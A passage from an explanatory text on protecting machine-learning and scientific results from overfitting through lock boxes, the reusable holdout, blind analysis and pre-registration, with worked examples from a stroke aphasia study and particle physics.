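| 20 | 80 | ±19 | × 1.3 |
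| 30 | 70 | ±15 | × 1.6 |
| 50 | 50 | ±12 | × 2.7 |
| 72 | 28 | ±10 | × 11 |

With 20 people in the lock box, a score of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to 94%. The test also has little power. The model must get at least 15 of the 20 right to beat chance at the 5% level, and a model whose true accuracy is 75% will miss that threshold in 38% of studies.

Training on fewer people reduces accuracy severely for least squares with many features, but only mildly for a heavily penalised model or for a signal as simple as the one in the depression scans, where accuracy stopped improving at about 30 training cases. Researchers can also retrain the finished analysis on all 100 people after opening the lock box. The published score will then tend to be slightly too low for the final model, because it comes from a model trained on fewer people.

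### A stroke study with one lock box

*Predicting recovery following stroke* (2024) is a good example of a lock box in use. Adam White and his colleagues tried to predict which of 758 stroke survivors had aphasia, a loss of language ability, from their brain scans and clinical data. They classed the 34% of patients who scored below 60 on a spoken picture-description test as aphasic.

The researchers divided the patients into five groups, balanced for time since the stroke, initial severity of the language problem, size of the damage in the left half of the brain, and score on the picture test. They kept one group as the lock box and ran four-fold cross-validation on the other four to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training.

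They compared ten algorithms. The simplest was a logistic regression on the size of the damage, the initial severity and the time since the stroke, and the other nine were neural networks. The table shows lock-box results for the logistic regression and three of the networks. Balanced accuracy weights the aphasic and non-aphasic groups equally.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
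| Logistic regression | Three clinical features | 84.7% | 81.3% |
| 3D network | Whole scans | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| 2D network | Slices of the scans, plus the three features as symbols | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| 2D network | Seven key brain regions, plus the three features as symbols | 86.6% | 85.4% |

Logistic regression had the second-highest accuracy of the ten and the fifth-highest balanced accuracy. The best network's 1.9-point lead in accuracy amounts to about three of the roughly 152 patients in the lock box. White and colleagues found that the best network was significantly better than logistic regression after correction for multiple comparisons, but they do not claim that deep learning substantially outperforms traditional methods. They suggest that even 758 patients may be too few for a network to learn subtle patterns of damage.

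The networks also trained on less data. Each used three of the four groups, about 455 patients, because the fourth determined when to stop training. The logistic regression had no settings to tune, so it could train on all 606.

Much of the best network's advantage came from pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without pretraining, its balanced accuracy was 82.3% instead of 85.5%, only one percentage point ahead of logistic regression. (The paper gives the pretrained figure as both 85.4% and 85.5%.) The lock box is small, so the size of the gain is uncertain, although the difference is more precise than either score because both versions were tested on the same patients.

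White and colleagues concede that choosing the best of ten models by their lock-box scores slightly inflates the chosen model's score. They write that they would ideally have had two lock boxes, one to choose the best algorithm and another to measure its accuracy. A second box of the same size would have left about 455 patients for all training and tuning.

They were stricter about a version of the best network without the lesion-size symbol. It had a balanced accuracy of 86.6%, the highest in the paper, but they did not count it as their best result because they had not chosen its features by cross-validation.

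The balanced groups are another reason for caution. White and colleagues acknowledge that balancing probably raised accuracy, because it made the lock box closely resemble the training data. Patients at another hospital would differ more from the training data, and so would their scans, since this study's scans all came from research scanners. White and colleagues regard replication on a new dataset, preferably by another research group, as the ultimate test.

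### The reusable holdout

A lock box that works only once is expensive, so computer scientists have looked for a safe way to use one repeatedly. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data but never sees the holdout data. Instead, the analyst submits a model to a program, which does the following:

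1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted by much.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy plus a small random number, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

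The program also adds random noise to the threshold, so an analyst can't work out the exact holdout score by submitting many similar models.

The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing anything about individuals. The noise hides the influence of any single case on the answers, so an analyst can't tailor a model to the quirks of single cases. The program can answer a very large number of questions, provided that few of them involve an overfitted model. The number of uses grows roughly with the square of the number of holdout cases (Hardt, 2015, *The reusable holdout*).

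Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise, with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 features. Their simulated analyst kept features that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout essentially eliminated the overfitting to the holdout set. When the researchers made 20 of the features weakly informative, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

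The guarantee requires far more holdout cases than the experiment used. By Dwork and colleagues' theorem, answering 100 questions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, takes about 1.4 million holdout cases. They did not intend the constants in the proof for practical use, but a standard bound for 100 models fixed in advance requires only about 415 cases. In theory, then, allowing each question to depend on earlier answers requires far more data.

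Varoquaux calls the method elegant but writes that it "does not fix the intrinsic uncertainty in the measurement". With a holdout set of 20 people, a model that is truly right 75% of the time and scores 75% on the training data has only a 20% chance of a holdout score within 4 points of its training score, because it must get exactly 15 people right. In the other 80% of cases, the method would usually report overfitting where there is none and use up its budget. Raising the threshold from 4 to 19 points would prevent most of these false alarms, but the method would then miss most cases in which tuning had inflated the score by 10 points.

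A University of Pennsylvania press release, *New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem* (2015), said the method would give stronger findings "from smaller amounts of data". That is fair if the alternative is to collect a new holdout set for every test, but the method does not help a study that can hold out only 20 people. Hosseini and colleagues add that it only limits how wrong the reported scores can be, so measuring the final model's true accuracy still requires a second lock box.

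### Hiding the answer

Researchers can also use all their data but hide the result from themselves. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes a blind analysis as a measurement "performed without looking at the answer". The physicist Frank Dunnington did this in 1932 when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His calculation depended on an angle of about 340° in his apparatus. According to Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, he asked his machinist to make the angle close to 340° but not exactly that. Without the exact angle, he could not calculate the answer until he had finished everything else.

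Particle physicists took up the idea much later, after some embarrassing mistakes. The best known, the split A2, began in the mid-1960s, when a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured the mass of a particle called the A2 and found two peaks close together where there should have been one. Theorists spent several years trying to explain the split, but similar experiments found no sign of it. According to Harrison's *Blind Analysis*, the group's spokesman revealed at a conference in 1971 that the group had discarded entire runs in which the split did not appear, on the grounds that the running conditions had been poor. Physicists widely regard this as innocent bias. The group had a plausible reason for each exclusion, but it looked for reasons only when the split was missing.

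In 1984, the Crystal Ball collaboration reported a new particle about nine times as heavy as a proton. The team had chosen its event-selection criteria while looking at the data, and removing one of them made the signal vanish. The team then analysed a second batch of data blind and found no particle.

Klein and Roodman show how small biases can add up to what looks like a promising discovery. Suppose an analysis starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten selection rules in turn, each of which should keep 90% of them. If the researchers unconsciously adjust each rule to keep 1% more events than it should in the region of interest, the final excess is about 3 standard deviations.

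Klein and Roodman date the modern use of blind analysis to about 1990, when an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory searched for a rare particle decay. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces it to an earlier suggestion by Luis Alvarez to a group that claimed to have found free quarks. After the group adopted his suggestion, it published no further results on them. Physicists now use two main techniques:

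- With a hidden signal box, they exclude the region where a signal would appear and tune the analysis on simulations and on the surrounding data. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson quarantined part of their new data in this way, as Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* describes.
- With a hidden offset, the software adds a secret random number to the result. The researchers can see how precise the measurement is, but not its value. In the KTeV experiment, two teams worked with different secret numbers, then compared their results under a shared number before revealing the answer. They announced the answer publicly a week later and made no changes to the analysis in between.

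Hosseini and colleagues suggest similar techniques for classifiers. Researchers can scramble the labels, add an artificial signal to some recordings and tune the analysis to detect it. They then restore the original data and calculate the real accuracy. Alternatively, they can tune the analysis on a different comparison that is statistically independent of the one they care about. Either way, noise in the relationship between the recordings and the true labels can't influence the settings, so researchers can use all the data for both tuning and testing.

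However, the artificial signal has to resemble the real one, or the analysis will be tuned for the wrong task. Blind analysis can also hide unexpected results. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was so busy reducing the background in its search for a decay that it missed a signal about 100 times stronger than expected, which it could have seen on the first day. They note that letting researchers explore part of the data freely avoids this problem. Blind analysis removes only the bias that comes from knowing the answer, so it does not correct for a faulty instrument or an unrepresentative sample.

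Blind analysis, like a lock box, protects a result only until the researchers see it. The unwritten rule in particle physics is to change nothing afterwards unless leaving it unchanged would be plainly foolish. Researchers at BaBar, an experiment in California, sometimes improved a blind analysis while adding new data. They no longer called the updated result blind, according to *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*.

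### Fixing the analysis in advance

Pre-registration means publishing a complete, time-stamped analysis plan before analysing the data. If the plan fixes every hyperparameter, the scores can't influence any choice, so ordinary cross-validation gives a fair estimate and every participant's data can be used for both training and testing. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan beforehand and the journal publishes the article whatever the result. This also prevents selective publication, which none of the other safeguards can do. Similarly, medical journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors require researchers to enter clinical trials in a public registry before starting them.

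Pre-registration prevents researchers from tuning the analysis on the new data. Hardt considers it too restrictive for most modern data analysis, where each step depends on the results of the last. But a plan can include automatic tuning inside nested cross-validation, as long as it specifies the whole search. It can't anticipate every problem with the recordings, and a researcher who departs from it after seeing the scores loses its protection against overfitting.

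Pre-registration is also weaker when the data are already public. In *Data Gluttony*, Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2025) describe how one researcher publishes a result from a shared dataset, and another reads it and tests a related hypothesis on the same data. Even if the second researcher has never opened the dataset, the hypothesis already depends on its noise. The same problem affects a lock box drawn from a well-known dataset. Dale and colleagues recommend that each study use only as much shared data as it needs, which leaves some cases unused for later studies. This works for large medical registries, but a dataset of 100 people is too small to leave cases unused.

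### Choosing a safeguard

| Safeguard | Requirement | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock box | People whose data nobody touches until the end | Reveals over-hyping in the final model | Fewer people for training, and only one test |
| Nested cross-validation | Tuning that a program can repeat without human help | Keeps automatic tuning from inflating the score | More computing, and settings that may differ between rounds |
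| Blind analysis | A way to hide the answer and still tune usefully | Keeps the hoped-for result from influencing choices | Slower work, and a risk of tuning for the wrong signal |
| Pre-registration | Good settings from earlier work | Prevents over-hyping | No adjustment after seeing results |
| Reusable holdout | Thousands of holdout cases | Limits overfitting from repeated tests | Noisy answers and a limited budget |

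Hosseini and colleagues recommend pre-registration when a plan already exists. They suggest blind analysis for adapting to variation unrelated to the prediction, for example to find when a brain response occurs. Nested cross-validation suits automatic tuning when the chosen values are of no particular interest. When the values do matter, it is a problem that different rounds may select different ones, such as different brain regions. A lock box, preferably a large one, suits analyses that people tune partly by hand. Researchers can also combine methods, for example by tuning blind to limit over-hyping and then opening a lock box to check for it.

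For a study of 100 people, methods that set no one aside have a clear advantage over a lock box. At 75% accuracy, testing on all 100 gives a margin of error of 8 or 9 points under ideal conditions, compared with 19 points for a lock box of 20. Cross-validation on real data has a somewhat larger margin than the ideal, but still a much smaller one than the lock box. A lock box makes more sense for 1,000 people, since researchers could set aside 290 and still have 710 for training and tuning.

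Hosseini and colleagues call a machine-learning analysis safe if its results are not over-hyped, and effective if its settings are good enough to pick out the signal. They compare safety to low variance and effectiveness to low bias. The safeguards mostly make an analysis safe by limiting how much researchers can tune it. This limit matters little when researchers can easily collect new data for every round of adjustments, but when data are scarce, they often have to choose between a highly tuned analysis that is over-hyped and a weakly tuned one that is not. Hosseini and colleagues advise them to use expert knowledge to make good choices at the start and, ideally, to pre-register those choices before looking at the data.
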